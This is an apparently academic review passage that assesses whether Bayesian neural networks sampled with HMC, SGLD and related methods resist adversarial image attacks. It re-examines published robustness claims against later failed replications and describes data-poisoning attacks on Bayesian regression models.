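The vanishing-gradient theorem applies only at points on the data surface. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, tried to rule out adversarial examples everywhere. They argued that a model can be safe if its predictions are correct near the data and uncertain elsewhere. This argument does not rely on cancelling gradients.

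In this argument, an input counts as adversarial only if the model classifies it confidently, so a change that only makes the model unsure does not count. In a two-class problem, "confident" means that the average probability of a class is above $1-\eta$ or below $\eta$, typically with $\eta=0.1$. An adversarial example is either an input far from the data that the model classifies confidently, or a slightly changed version of a confidently classified input that the model confidently assigns to the other class.

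An idealised classifier meets two conditions:

- **Invariance.** It is correct with probability 1 on all training examples and on every transformed version of them that leaves the true label unchanged, such as a shifted digit. By continuity, a ball around each of these points then also receives confident, correct predictions.
- **Uncertainty.** Outside all of these balls, the sampled networks disagree strongly. Gal and Smith measure the disagreement by the mutual information between the weights and the label, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It must exceed $H(\eta)$, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. For $\eta=0.1$ that is 0.47 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit.

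The proof has two cases. An input inside one of the balls gets the same class as the point at the ball's centre, so it is not adversarial. For an input outside all the balls, the mutual information exceeds $H(\eta)$, and the entropy of the average prediction is at least as large as the mutual information. The average probability therefore lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, so the model is not confident and the input is not adversarial.

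Read strictly, the uncertainty condition is slightly too strong. At the edge of a ball, continuity keeps the entropy of the average prediction at or below $H(\eta)$. The condition requires the mutual information to be above $H(\eta)$, but mutual information cannot exceed that entropy, so no continuous model can satisfy both. The condition is easy to weaken, because the proof only needs the entropy of the average prediction to be at least $H(\eta)$ outside the region of correct, confident predictions.

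Gal and Smith illustrate the conditions with a toy problem from earlier work, whose two classes are concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. The label depends only on the distance from the centre, so every rotation preserves it. A rotation-invariant Bayesian network would need just one training point from each sphere to classify both spheres completely, and it could still be uncertain everywhere else. Without the built-in invariance, an ideal Bayesian network would also have no adversarial examples, but only because it would be uncertain about nearly every point on the spheres outside its training set. The invariance condition is meant to exclude networks like this, which are safe but not useful.

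For real data, nobody can list all the transformations. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after changes in lighting, posture, background and breed, and no architecture has all of these built in. Carbone and colleagues object that it is unclear how to check the conditions in practice, since this would mean verifying that the network is invariant under all the symmetries of the data. Gal and Smith largely concede this, saying that the invariances of real-world data are very difficult to define and that their result is not an existence proof.

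Low test error is indirect evidence that a model has learned most of the relevant invariances, because a model with zero error on the data distribution must have learned them at almost every point that the distribution produces. But an attacker's images, unlike test images, generally do not come from that distribution. Low test error also gives no information about the uncertainty condition, which concerns the rest of the input space. Checking that condition directly would mean finding the most confident wrong prediction anywhere outside the balls, which is the same search problem the attacker faces. Gal and Smith themselves found pockets of false confidence in Monte Carlo dropout.

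Being Bayesian also does not guarantee that uncertainty grows quickly enough. Gal and Smith note that a Gaussian process may become uncertain too slowly with distance from the data, or not at all, depending on its kernel. The samples must come to disagree faster than their average can move towards the wrong class. The two-input linear classifier meets this condition because its average never favours the wrong class. If its score for the correct class is large, the average probability falls below 0.9 once $s\delta$ reaches roughly 0.8 times the score, but no such calculation is available for most deep networks.

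Even a model that met both conditions would protect only an operator who can reject uncertain inputs. If the system must always choose a class, an attacker can cause an error by lowering the average probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.45, although the input would not be adversarial under Gal and Smith's definition.

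## Experiments in which sampled networks resisted attack

The theorem about vanishing gradients applies to infinitely wide networks, so experiments are needed to show how real ones behave. Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups sampled the posteriors of small image classifiers, attacked the sampled networks, and reported that they resisted much better than ordinary networks. These early tests were mild by later standards. Most of the images came from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing in the same small grey format), and none of the groups used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that later became a common test of defences. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to a tenth of the full range.

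### SGLD and a network distilled from it

Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, ran SGLD on two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST with about 30,000 weights and one for CIFAR-10 with about 185,000. They ran each chain for a million iterations, discarded the first 1,000 (MNIST) or 10,000 (CIFAR-10), and kept every hundredth network after that, leaving nearly 10,000 samples per chain. They held the step size fixed, so the samples come from a somewhat biased approximation to the posterior.

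A white-box attack on so many networks has a storage problem. At four bytes per weight, the CIFAR-10 samples take up about 7 gigabytes, and larger networks would take far more. Vadera and colleagues avoid holding them all at once by adding up the gradients one network at a time:

$$g=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla_x\mathcal L\big(x,y;\theta^{(s)}\big)$$

The attacker loads one sample at a time, computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the image, adds this to a running total and discards the sample, so memory use doesn't depend on $S$. An attacker who has the training data, the starting weights and the random seed can rerun the chain to produce the same samples in order, instead of storing the networks. This saves storage but takes more computation. A 40-step PGD attack would require running the million-iteration chain 40 times, once per step, although each run can serve a whole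 batch of images.

The sum $g$ is the gradient of the average of the samples' losses. Vadera and colleagues treat it as the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction, but the two gradients can point in different directions when the samples disagree. Their attack may therefore be weaker than the "incredibly strong" one they describe.

The experiments used FGSM and 40-step PGD at radii from 0.05 to 0.3 on MNIST and from 0.005 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 range includes the common radius of 8/255 (about 0.03). They excluded any image that one of the models misclassified before the attack, and plotted the share of the remaining images on which the attack succeeded. The SGLD average was significantly harder to fool than the same network trained conventionally, and adding more samples made it more accurate and more robust.

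Vadera and colleagues used coarse PGD steps. They define the step size as at most the radius divided by the number of steps, which for MNIST allows no more than 0.0075 even at the largest radius, but they report using 0.05. One step therefore covers the entire smallest radius, and PGD can jump back and forth between the edges of the allowed range instead of converging on a good attack. The ordinary network did worse under the same attack, so the comparison is still informative, but the measured resistance is probably too high in absolute terms.

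Vadera and colleagues also tested Bayesian dark knowledge, a method that trains a single "student" network to replace the thousands of sampled networks at prediction time. After each SGLD step, the method trains the student on a minibatch of training images with a little random noise added, moving its class probabilities towards those of the current sample. Over many steps, the student's predictions come to approximate the average of the samples' predictions.

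The student was only marginally more robust than an ordinary network. Adding more noise to its training images helped a little but reduced its accuracy on clean images. Vadera and colleagues conclude that the student fails to reproduce the average prediction away from the training data, which is plausible, since it was trained only on inputs close to that data. But the attacks also differed in quality, because the student is a single network and its attacker had its exact gradient, whereas the attacker of the full sample set had only the sum above. Vadera and colleagues do not report running the images that fooled the student through the full sample set, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

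### SGHMC under a single gradient step

There is much less evidence for SGHMC. In *An Adaptive Empirical Bayesian Method for Sparse Deep Learning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested adversarial robustness only as a side experiment. Their main goal was to train networks in which most weights are close to zero. They used a spike-and-slab prior, which mixes two distributions for each weight, one that shrinks it strongly and one that gives it more freedom, and they adjusted the mixture while sampling.

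Deng and colleagues compared four versions of a network with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 670,000 weights on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST: ordinary training, ordinary training with dropout, plain SGHMC, and SGHMC with an adaptive sparse prior. They attacked only with FGSM, at radii from 0.1 to 0.5. They saw no significant difference between the four at the smaller radii, but the sampled networks were more accurate as the radius grew. At 0.5 on MNIST, both ordinary versions did no better than guessing, while SGHMC with the sparse prior scored roughly 11 percentage points higher than they did and 1 point higher than plain SGHMC.

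The last result, an accuracy of about 21 per cent, must reflect the weakness of FGSM rather than the robustness of the network. An attacker with a radius of 0.5 can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns every test image into the same grey square. A classifier gives that square a single answer, which is correct for at most one digit, or about 11 per cent of the MNIST test set. FGSM therefore missed adversarial images within that radius.

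Deng and colleagues also sampled at unusually high inverse temperatures, raising the posterior density to the power of 1,000 for MNIST and 2,500 for Fashion-MNIST. This concentrates the samples tightly around the highest peaks, so the networks in the average probably differed much less from each other than networks from the true posterior would. The experiment is weak evidence for or against the robustness of posterior sampling.

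### HMC on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

The most prominent results are for HMC and come from Carbone and colleagues, who also proved the vanishing-gradient theorem. They attacked a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 512 units, using 500 test images and a radius of 0.1. They computed each attack gradient from 250 posterior samples and ran PGD for 15 steps from one starting point. For comparison, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1. The table gives the robust accuracy they reported, along with their results for variational inference.

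| Data and method | Random changes | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues take this as evidence that the gradients had vanished, leaving FGSM and PGD without a useful direction. But the random changes stay within the same radius, so an attacker could have used them too. Robust accuracy for HMC on MNIST was therefore at most 85.0 per cent, and the figures of 96.0 and 97.0 per cent overstate it because the gradient attacks were weak.

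Vanishing gradients alone would not produce this pattern either. If the average gradient were so small that its signs were arbitrary, FGSM would change the pixels at random and should do roughly as much damage as the random attack, but it did far less. One possible reason is that the computed gradient was exactly zero for many images, which can happen when the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to 1. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM then returns the image unchanged. Alternatively, the code may have contained a mistake. Feng and colleagues later re-ran the HMC experiments and found the networks vulnerable.

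The HMC paths were also short. Carbone and colleagues list 10 leapfrog steps of size 0.005 for this network, which gives a path length of 0.05. Izmailov and colleagues used paths of length 0.7 on a different network. With paths as short as 0.05, HMC behaves much like a random walk, and the samples may all come from a small part of the posterior.

Bortolussi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same architecture but longer paths (20 steps of 0.025). They computed the attack gradient from 50 samples, kept the radius at 0.1 for MNIST and reduced it to 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST. They also added the Carlini–Wagner attack. In its usual form, this attack uses the network's raw scores instead of the cross-entropy loss and searches for the smallest change that gives a wrong class the highest score.

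| Data and method | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

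These results look more credible than those of 2020. PGD now lowers accuracy more than FGSM in every row, as it should, and the table includes accuracy without an attack. HMC's robust accuracy on MNIST under PGD is 86.4 per cent rather than the earlier 97.0, still far above the ordinary network's 33.4 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD lowers the HMC network's accuracy by 19 points even at half the radius. The table no longer includes accuracy under random changes, so readers can't repeat the check that exposed the problem with the earlier numbers. The settings also list 250 posterior samples, and if the prediction averaged all of them, an attack using 50 took only a fifth of the model into account.

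The HMC network is also the least accurate of the three on both data sets. On MNIST it misclassifies 8.6 per cent of clean images, over five times as many as the ordinary network. This fits poorly with Bortolussi and colleagues' explanation. In their theory, a network comes closer to the protected limit as it fits the data better, and they attribute the weaker results on Fashion-MNIST to lower accuracy on that data set. Yet within each data set, the less accurate methods are more robust. A network that fits the training data loosely may respond less sharply to any change in its input, which could explain some of the resistance without any cancellation between samples.

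### Accuracy and robustness across many networks

Both papers include a larger study that compares networks trained by the same method. Carbone and colleagues trained more than 1,000 networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with HMC or variational inference, along with ordinary networks, and attacked them with FGSM. They measured the largest change in any class's predicted probability, averaged over test images, and counted smaller changes as greater robustness. Among accurate ordinary networks, robustness fell as accuracy rose, which is a familiar trade-off. The trend was reversed among HMC networks, and wider HMC networks were also more robust. Networks trained with variational inference behaved more like ordinary ones, with robustness tending to fall as accuracy rose.

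The HMC trend matches the theory's prediction, but it could have other causes. The HMC grid combines 27 architectures with 36 sampler configurations, some of which use extremely short paths. A path of 10 steps of size 0.0001 barely moves the weights. The less accurate networks may therefore include many from chains that never reached a plausible region, and the trend would then partly reflect differences in sampling quality.

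The robustness measure also favours confident networks. If the probability of the correct class is 0.9999, an attack that halves the log-odds of that class lowers the probability only to 0.99. An accurate, confident network can look stable after a single FGSM step even though a few more steps would change its answer. Carbone and colleagues used a different radius for each training method, so their study cannot show how much more robust HMC is than the other methods. They also used no attack stronger than FGSM.

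The closest match between theory and measurement is in the earlier regression example with all the data on the line $x_1=x_2$. Bortolussi and colleagues also trained finite networks on this data and measured the slope of the prediction perpendicular to the line at 70 points. As the number of hidden units rose from 16 to 512, the average slope fell from 0.113 to 0.048 with HMC, assuming a noise level of 0.1, and from 0.434 to 0.123 with ordinary training. The slope along the line hardly changed with width in either case. Averaging therefore flattened the prediction perpendicular to the line in a network of modest size. But the data lie on a line through the origin, which is the case the theorem covers, and the slopes were measured only at points on that line.

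### Attacks on one sample at a time

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked what share of the networks in the posterior have an adversarial example near a given image. To estimate it, they draw a network, check whether such an example exists for that network, and repeat. To get an estimate within a tolerance $t$ of the truth, except with probability $\gamma$, they need at most

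$$n>\frac{1}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

samples. With both values at 0.075, that means 292 networks per image, and fewer if nearly all the networks give the same result.

The experiments checked the robustness of each sampled network in one of two ways. The first used a verifier, a program that computes the range of outputs a network can produce over a whole region of inputs. This proves whether the region contains an adversarial input, but it was so slow that it was used only on a small patch of pixels in two images, with a network that distinguished ones from sevens. The second attacked each network with FGSM or PGD, using 50 images from the full MNIST set and two classes of German traffic signs. With this method, the statistical guarantee covers only whether the attack succeeds, so a network that survives a weak attack counts as robust. The guarantee also assumes independent samples,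 but samples from an HMC chain are correlated.

On MNIST, with a single hidden layer of 512 units, the HMC networks were the most robust to strong attacks. Monte Carlo dropout did best against weak attacks but failed abruptly as attacks grew stronger. On the traffic signs, where the convolutional network had 4.3 million weights, HMC was the most robust method in every test, though sometimes less accurate than the others. On MNIST, HMC's accuracy was only about 87 per cent.

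Cardelli and colleagues computed a separate attack for each network, so gradients could not cancel between samples. If HMC networks resist even these attacks, the reason must lie in the individual networks, such as smaller weights or a looser fit to the data. The vanishing-gradient theorem, which often appears alongside these results, describes a different effect, since it allows every individual network to be fragile.

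### Attacks that do not use the model's gradients

A gradient-free attack uses only a model's outputs. If a posterior average also resisted such attacks, vanishing gradients would not fully explain its resistance, and the case for real robustness would be stronger. Bortolussi and colleagues tested this by running the ZOO attack on their most accurate MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks. They report that ZOO was substantially less effective against Bayesian networks than against ordinary ones, and that networks sampled with HMC resisted it better than those trained with variational inference. They plot these results but don't give a query budget.

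ZOO is a poor test of this question, however, because it estimates the gradient from queries. In its usual form it raises one pixel by a small amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{\mathcal L(x+he_i)-\mathcal L(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a change to pixel $i$ alone. A full estimate for an MNIST image takes 1,568 queries, each using every posterior sample. The method helps when a defence hides its gradients, for example by including a step that the software can't differentiate, but not when the average prediction is actually flat at the starting image. In the earlier example of a single ReLU unit with an unused input, the average output is 1.40 whether that input is 2 or −2. The two values cancel in the formula, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero even though both changes are harmful. Bortolussi and colleagues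 suggest that vanishing gradients may protect against some gradient-free attacks.

Random search avoids this problem because it keeps any change that raises the loss, whatever the slope. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, included one such attack, Square, in tests on all 43 classes of German traffic signs. At a radius of 0.10, it reduced an ordinary network to 15 per cent accuracy, while the Bayesian versions kept between 68 and 86 per cent. But these were transfer attacks, because Pang and colleagues computed every attack against the ordinary network and then tested the Bayesian ones on the resulting images. They also used variational inference instead of sampling. They did not test a second, separately trained ordinary network, which might have resisted some of the same images.

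Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, attacked Bayesian networks directly, using genetic algorithms and other gradient-free methods. Bortolussi and colleagues, who include two of the three, cite this work as evidence that Bayesian networks are more robust to gradient-free attacks. However, its main finding weakens the evidence of robustness from the experiments described here. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, gradient-free search found adversarial examples considerably more often than gradient attacks did, so robust accuracy measured with FGSM or PGD alone was too high.

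## Experiments in which sampled networks failed

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one, because no later experiment can undo the discovery of an input within the attack radius that fools the network. Feng and colleagues found such inputs for nearly every image they tried. They re-ran the published HMC experiments on MNIST, then trained and attacked their own HMC networks.

### The published networks, attacked again

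Carbone and colleagues reported robust accuracies of 96.0 per cent under FGSM and 97.0 per cent under PGD for HMC networks on MNIST. Feng and colleagues corrected errors in how the public code computed the attack gradient, then reran it. The HMC networks classified 95.9 per cent of clean images correctly, but only 11.6 per cent after FGSM and 2.2 per cent after 40 steps of PGD.

The networks trained with variational inference also failed. Their reported robust accuracy was about 94 per cent under both attacks, but in the re-run it was 51.5 per cent under FGSM, which takes one gradient step, and 0.07 per cent under PGD, which took forty. Testing with FGSM alone would have made these networks seem fairly robust.

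The re-run changed the attack radius as well as the code. Carbone and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 and 15 PGD steps, whereas Feng and colleagues describe breaking the networks at 0.3, the usual radius for MNIST. The fall from 97.0 to 2.2 per cent therefore combines the effects of the corrections and a radius three times as large, and it doesn't show how the same networks would have done at 0.1. The failure at 0.3 is still real, because a person can easily read a digit even when its white strokes darken to 0.7 and the black background brightens to 0.3.

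On Fashion-MNIST, Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6 per cent accuracy for HMC under PGD at radius 0.1, while the HMC networks that Feng and colleagues trained themselves scored 6.7 per cent at the same radius. The architectures differed, with a fully connected network in the first case and a convolutional one in the second. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) reported 40 per cent for HMC at this radius in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*. Feng and colleagues found the same coding errors in that paper's code and put the corrected value at around 6 per cent.

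### Newly trained HMC networks

For their own tests, Feng and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They compared HMC with Monte Carlo dropout, standard variational inference, and function-space variational inference, a newer method that fits a distribution over the functions a network computes instead of over its weights. The baseline was an ordinary network with the same architecture. The attacker had white-box access and took 40 PGD steps, computing the gradient at each step from ten posterior samples. Predictions averaged 100 samples. The attack radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST.

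| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion, no attack | Fashion, FGSM | Fashion, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 21.44% | 0.57% | 92.33% | 32.79% | 6.73% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 10.19% | 0.52% | 93.04% | 18.45% | 5.37% |
| Variational inference | 99.21% | 2.60% | 0.64% | 92.58% | 13.95% | 5.50% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.27% | 41.94% | 0.60% | 92.58% | 23.93% | 5.45% |
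| Ordinary training | 99.34% | 37.18% | 1.10% | 92.27% | 34.73% | 8.02% |

Under PGD, the HMC average classified about 57 of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly, compared with about 110 for the ordinary network. HMC did worse in all four attack tests, by almost 16 percentage points under FGSM on MNIST and by less than 2 points in the other three. The gaps under PGD are too small to matter, and Feng and colleagues describe the robust accuracies as not significantly different. But if averaging had cancelled much of the attack gradient, HMC should have been clearly ahead, especially under FGSM, which uses only the gradient at the original image.

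PGD also lowers accuracy more than FGSM in every row, a check that the 2020 results failed. Accuracy under PGD is always below the 10 per cent expected from random guessing, so the attack is pushing the networks towards wrong answers, not just blurring the images.

The high clean accuracy of Feng and colleagues' networks makes their failure harder to dismiss, because Carbone and colleagues hoped that such accuracy would indicate closeness to the limit in which gradients vanish. By that standard, these networks, at 99.26 per cent, should have been much closer to the limit than the HMC network in the later paper by Bortolussi and colleagues, which classified only 91.4 per cent of clean MNIST digits correctly. PGD still broke them almost completely, although at a larger radius than the one at which the HMC network kept 86.4 per cent robust accuracy.

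The experiment probably did not test whether an attack also works on fresh posterior samples. Feng and colleagues describe a chain with only 100 retained samples, so the ten networks used at each attack step presumably came from the same 100 that made the prediction. If the attacker picked a new ten at random for each of the 40 steps, the attack would have used about 98 of the 100 at least once. The result therefore applies to a stored set of networks and is weaker evidence about a second, independent chain.

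HMC took too much computation for the larger CIFAR-10 networks, so the comparison on them covers only the variational methods. At the standard radius of 8/255, a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image classifier) trained in the ordinary way had 4.7 per cent robust accuracy under PGD. The three variational versions scored between 4.2 and 5.3 per cent.

### Smaller attack radii

A modest advantage for Bayesian averaging could go unnoticed at radii where every network fails. Feng and colleagues therefore also plotted robust accuracy from very small radii up to the standard ones. They retrained the networks with different prior variances, learning rates, weight penalties and training lengths, and plotted the highest and lowest robust accuracy at each radius. They found no marked advantage for the Bayesian networks. Robust accuracy depended heavily on the random seed and training settings at small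 radii, but hardly at all at the largest radius.

The ranges are wide, so this comparison can rule out a large advantage but not a small one. Most of the varied settings apply to optimisation rather than HMC, so the plots are more informative about variational inference. They still suggest caution about the earlier favourable results, many of which used small radii. A difference of 10 or 20 points between one Bayesian network and one ordinary network might come mostly from the training settings rather than from averaging.

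Feng and colleagues also re-ran an experiment from a 2021 paper by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues. *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization* added a penalty to variational training that was meant to make the network more robust, and claimed the largest benefit on MNIST at a radius of 0.16, which is below the standard radius. With the original attack code, 11.4 per cent of the images survived PGD at that radius. Feng and colleagues found that 4.2 per cent survived with the corrected code.

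### Whether the HMC chain had converged

The most serious objection to these results is that the HMC chain may have barely moved. Its 100 sampled networks would then be similar, and their average would behave much like a single network. That would explain why HMC and ordinary training gave nearly the same robust accuracy, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the true posterior.

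The set-up in Feng and colleagues' appendix gives some grounds for this worry. To save memory, they used 10,000 training images, a sixth of the MNIST training set. They discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, taking 20 leapfrog steps of size 0.001 for each. Each path was therefore 0.02 long, even shorter than the 0.05 of Carbone and colleagues. Izmailov and colleagues set the path length in proportion to the prior's standard deviation, which was about 0.45 in their work. Under their rule, a length of 0.02 would suit a standard deviation of about 0.013. Feng and colleagues' chain used about 4,000 gradients over 10,000 images, while Izmailov and colleagues used 70,248 full-data gradients for a single CIFAR-10 sample. Feng and colleagues report no convergence diagnostic, and with paths this short, successive samples are probably very similar.

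It is also unclear whether this chain produced the main results. In the appendix, Feng and colleagues write that the configuration "already" yields about 96 per cent accuracy on the test set, but the HMC network in their main table has 99.26 per cent, which means it makes less than a fifth as many errors. The lower figure matches the 95.9 per cent of the re-run networks, so the appendix may describe those networks, or it may describe an early trial that a longer run or more training images later improved. The appendix mentions HMC only on MNIST, although the main table also has HMC results for Fashion-MNIST.

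The reported network size is also inconsistent. Feng and colleagues say the network has 100,000 parameters and list its size as a limitation, since larger HMC networks might behave differently. But the layers they describe add up to about 431,000 or 824,000 weights, depending on how the convolutions treat the image border. These discrepancies do not make the attacks less successful, but together they prevent readers from working out how well the attacked chain had explored the posterior.

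Some evidence suggests that the HMC samples were not all copies of one network. On clean MNIST images, the average prediction was much less confident with HMC than with the variational methods. Its negative log-likelihood, averaged over rejection rates, was 0.20 (a probability of roughly 0.82 for the correct class), compared with 0.00 to 0.02 for the variational methods. Either the HMC networks disagreed with one another or each was unsure, and only disagreement would indicate varied samples.

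The favourable results of 2020 also came from very short HMC paths, so if the objection holds, they cannot show that the posterior is robust either. Bortolussi and colleagues used longer paths of 0.5, but nobody in this exchange attacked a chain run as carefully as the reference chains of Izmailov and colleagues, so the robustness of the exact posterior remains an open question. This matters less when deciding whether to deploy a sampled network, because the samples would come from an approximation that is practical to compute, and the practical approximations tested here offered no protection at standard radii.

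Feng and colleagues credit Arno Blaas's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2021), with the first evidence against the robustness claim. By their account, Blaas compared a network sampled with HMC to an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness. Their one-sentence summary omits the attack, the radius and the length of the chain, so the result is useful as corroboration but does not settle the question of convergence. Blaas co-authored a paper on the robustness of Gaussian processes with Laurenti and Patane, two of the six researchers who proved the vanishing-gradient theorem, so he was not an outside critic of the favourable work.

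Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied the role of the prior in a three-layer network, using variational inference. According to Feng and colleagues, narrow priors improved robustness by limiting how sharply the output could change with the input, but they also stopped the network from fitting the data. Wide priors had the opposite effect. This is consistent with the suspicion that the less accurate HMC networks in the favourable experiments resisted attacks partly because they fit the data loosely.

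### What remains open for minibatch samplers

Feng and colleagues did not test any stochastic gradient MCMC scheme, so their results do not directly address the favourable findings for SGLD by Vadera and colleagues or for SGHMC by Deng and colleagues, although both of those experiments used weak attacks.

SGLD and SGHMC would probably fail in the same way. Both target the same posterior as HMC, with some added bias, and a single chain tends to stay near its starting point, as a short HMC chain does. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of SGLD and SGHMC were closer to HMC's than those of variational inference were. PGD broke both HMC and variational inference, so samplers that fall between them in approximation accuracy are unlikely to be robust. Minibatch noise spreads the samples out a little more, but the theory gives no reason to expect this to make their input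 gradients cancel.

The vulnerability of cyclical sampling is harder to predict because its samples can come from several modes, whereas a fitted Gaussian covers one and a short HMC chain probably does too. An attacker would need a single change to the image that fools networks from many separate regions of weight space. The experiments with HMC and variational inference provide little evidence on whether such changes are easy to find.

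A direct test is now computationally feasible. Sommer and Rügamer describe a sampled network for CIFAR-10 with 11.2 million weights, a size at which Feng and colleagues could use only variational methods. A convincing test would compute the attack on one set of chains, measure accuracy on another, and repeat this at several perturbation radii, with equally well-tuned ordinary networks for comparison.

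### Attacks on the training data

FGSM and PGD change the input but not the posterior. In data poisoning, an attacker changes the posterior itself by altering the training data. Better sampling does not defend against this, because even an exact sampler would draw from the altered posterior.

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, developed an attack that invents no data at all. The attacker only deletes or copies genuine observations. Give each training example $i$ a whole-number weight $w_i$, where 0 means deleted, 1 unchanged and 2 duplicated. With $\ell_i(\theta)$ again the loss on example $i$, the victim's posterior becomes

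$$p_w(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\Big)$$

The attacker chooses a target distribution $p_A(\theta)$ and tries to bring $p_w$ close to it with a limited number of changes. Carreau and colleagues measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Its derivative with respect to one weight has a simple form:

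$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_A\,\|\,p_w\big)=\mathbb E_{p_A}[\ell_i(\theta)]-\mathbb E_{p_w}[\ell_i(\theta)]$$

If models drawn from the target fit an observation worse on average than models from the current posterior, the derivative is positive and the attacker should delete that observation. If they fit it better, the attacker should copy it. The attacker can estimate both averages from samples, using the same kind of MCMC run as the victim. The attack treats the observations' weights as continuous, follows the gradient, and then rounds the weights to whole numbers. A simpler variant changes one observation at a time.

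Changing a small part of the data had large effects. In a model of Boston house prices with 404 training examples, altering about 7 per cent of the data lowered the average coefficient for the number of rooms from 3.2 to 0.8, while the coefficient for the age of the house hardly changed. In data from a trial of small loans to 16,560 Mexican businesses, 20 changes reversed the conclusion by moving the estimated effect on profits from −4.71, with a 95 per cent interval that included zero, to 6.28, with an interval just above zero. The changes also shifted the estimated noise level considerably, which suggests that a few extreme profits dominated the original estimate. Carreau and colleagues observe that noisy data with outliers are easier to manipulate.

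An attacker might not need to know the victim's prior. When Carreau and colleagues repeated the housing attack under a different prior, it selected similar observations. Removing duplicates is only a partial defence, because genuine data often contain duplicates and the attacker can use only deletions, which are much harder to notice.

This method requires the attacker to specify an entire target posterior. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, removed this requirement. The attacker now picks one quantity $h(\theta)$, such as a single coefficient, and a desired average $m$ for it. The attack reduces the squared gap between the current average and $m$, and its gradient is

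$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\big(\mathbb E_{p_w}[h]-m\big)^2=-2\,\big(\mathbb E_{p_w}[h]-m\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p_w}\big(h(\theta),\,\ell_i(\theta)\big)$$

If the posterior average of $h$ is above the attacker's target, the attack removes observations that fit better when $h$ is large. For these observations, the covariance between $h$ and the loss is negative, so the derivative of the average with respect to their weight is positive. The attack constrains only this average, which makes the target easier to reach but can change other quantities. In a simulated regression with two correlated inputs, moving one coefficient from about 2 to 0 also moved the other from about −0.8 to 0.7. This took 100 changes to a dataset of 200 observations, a number that Naveiro and colleagues deliberately made large for illustration.

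The same method can change a decision. In a study of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, a regulator had to choose whether to order remediation for a new home at a cost of 2,000. The expected health cost of doing nothing was 2,188, so remediation was the better choice. The attack deleted 7 of the 919 homes in the survey, which reduced the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. All 7 were outside the new home's county, but they affected its estimate because the model shares information between counties. Naveiro and colleagues chose a county where the decision was already fairly close, so other decisions would probably take more deletions to reverse. In another variant, they increased the posterior variance of a coefficient more than tenfold while keeping its mean close to the original value, so poisoning can also corrupt the uncertainty estimate.

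Carreau and colleagues attacked linear regression and a logistic regression that classifies spam. Naveiro and colleagues attacked linear regression, a spatial model of soil pollution and the hierarchical radon model. Neither group attacked a neural network. Carreau and colleagues say their framework could attack deep Bayesian models, but that these are less attractive targets because their individual weights usually have no meaning.

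That reason is less persuasive for the newer attack, where $h(\theta)$ could be the probability a network assigns to a chosen class for a chosen image. Computation is the greater obstacle. Every step of either attack needs new samples from the reweighted posterior, and both groups reduce the work by starting each chain where the previous one stopped. On the CIFAR-10 network of Izmailov and colleagues, a single SGLD run took 10,000 passes through the data, so a hundred attack steps without this shortcut would take about a million. Nobody has shown that the shortcut is reliable for a posterior with many modes, where a chain that stays in its old mode could give a wrong estimate of the effect of a deletion.

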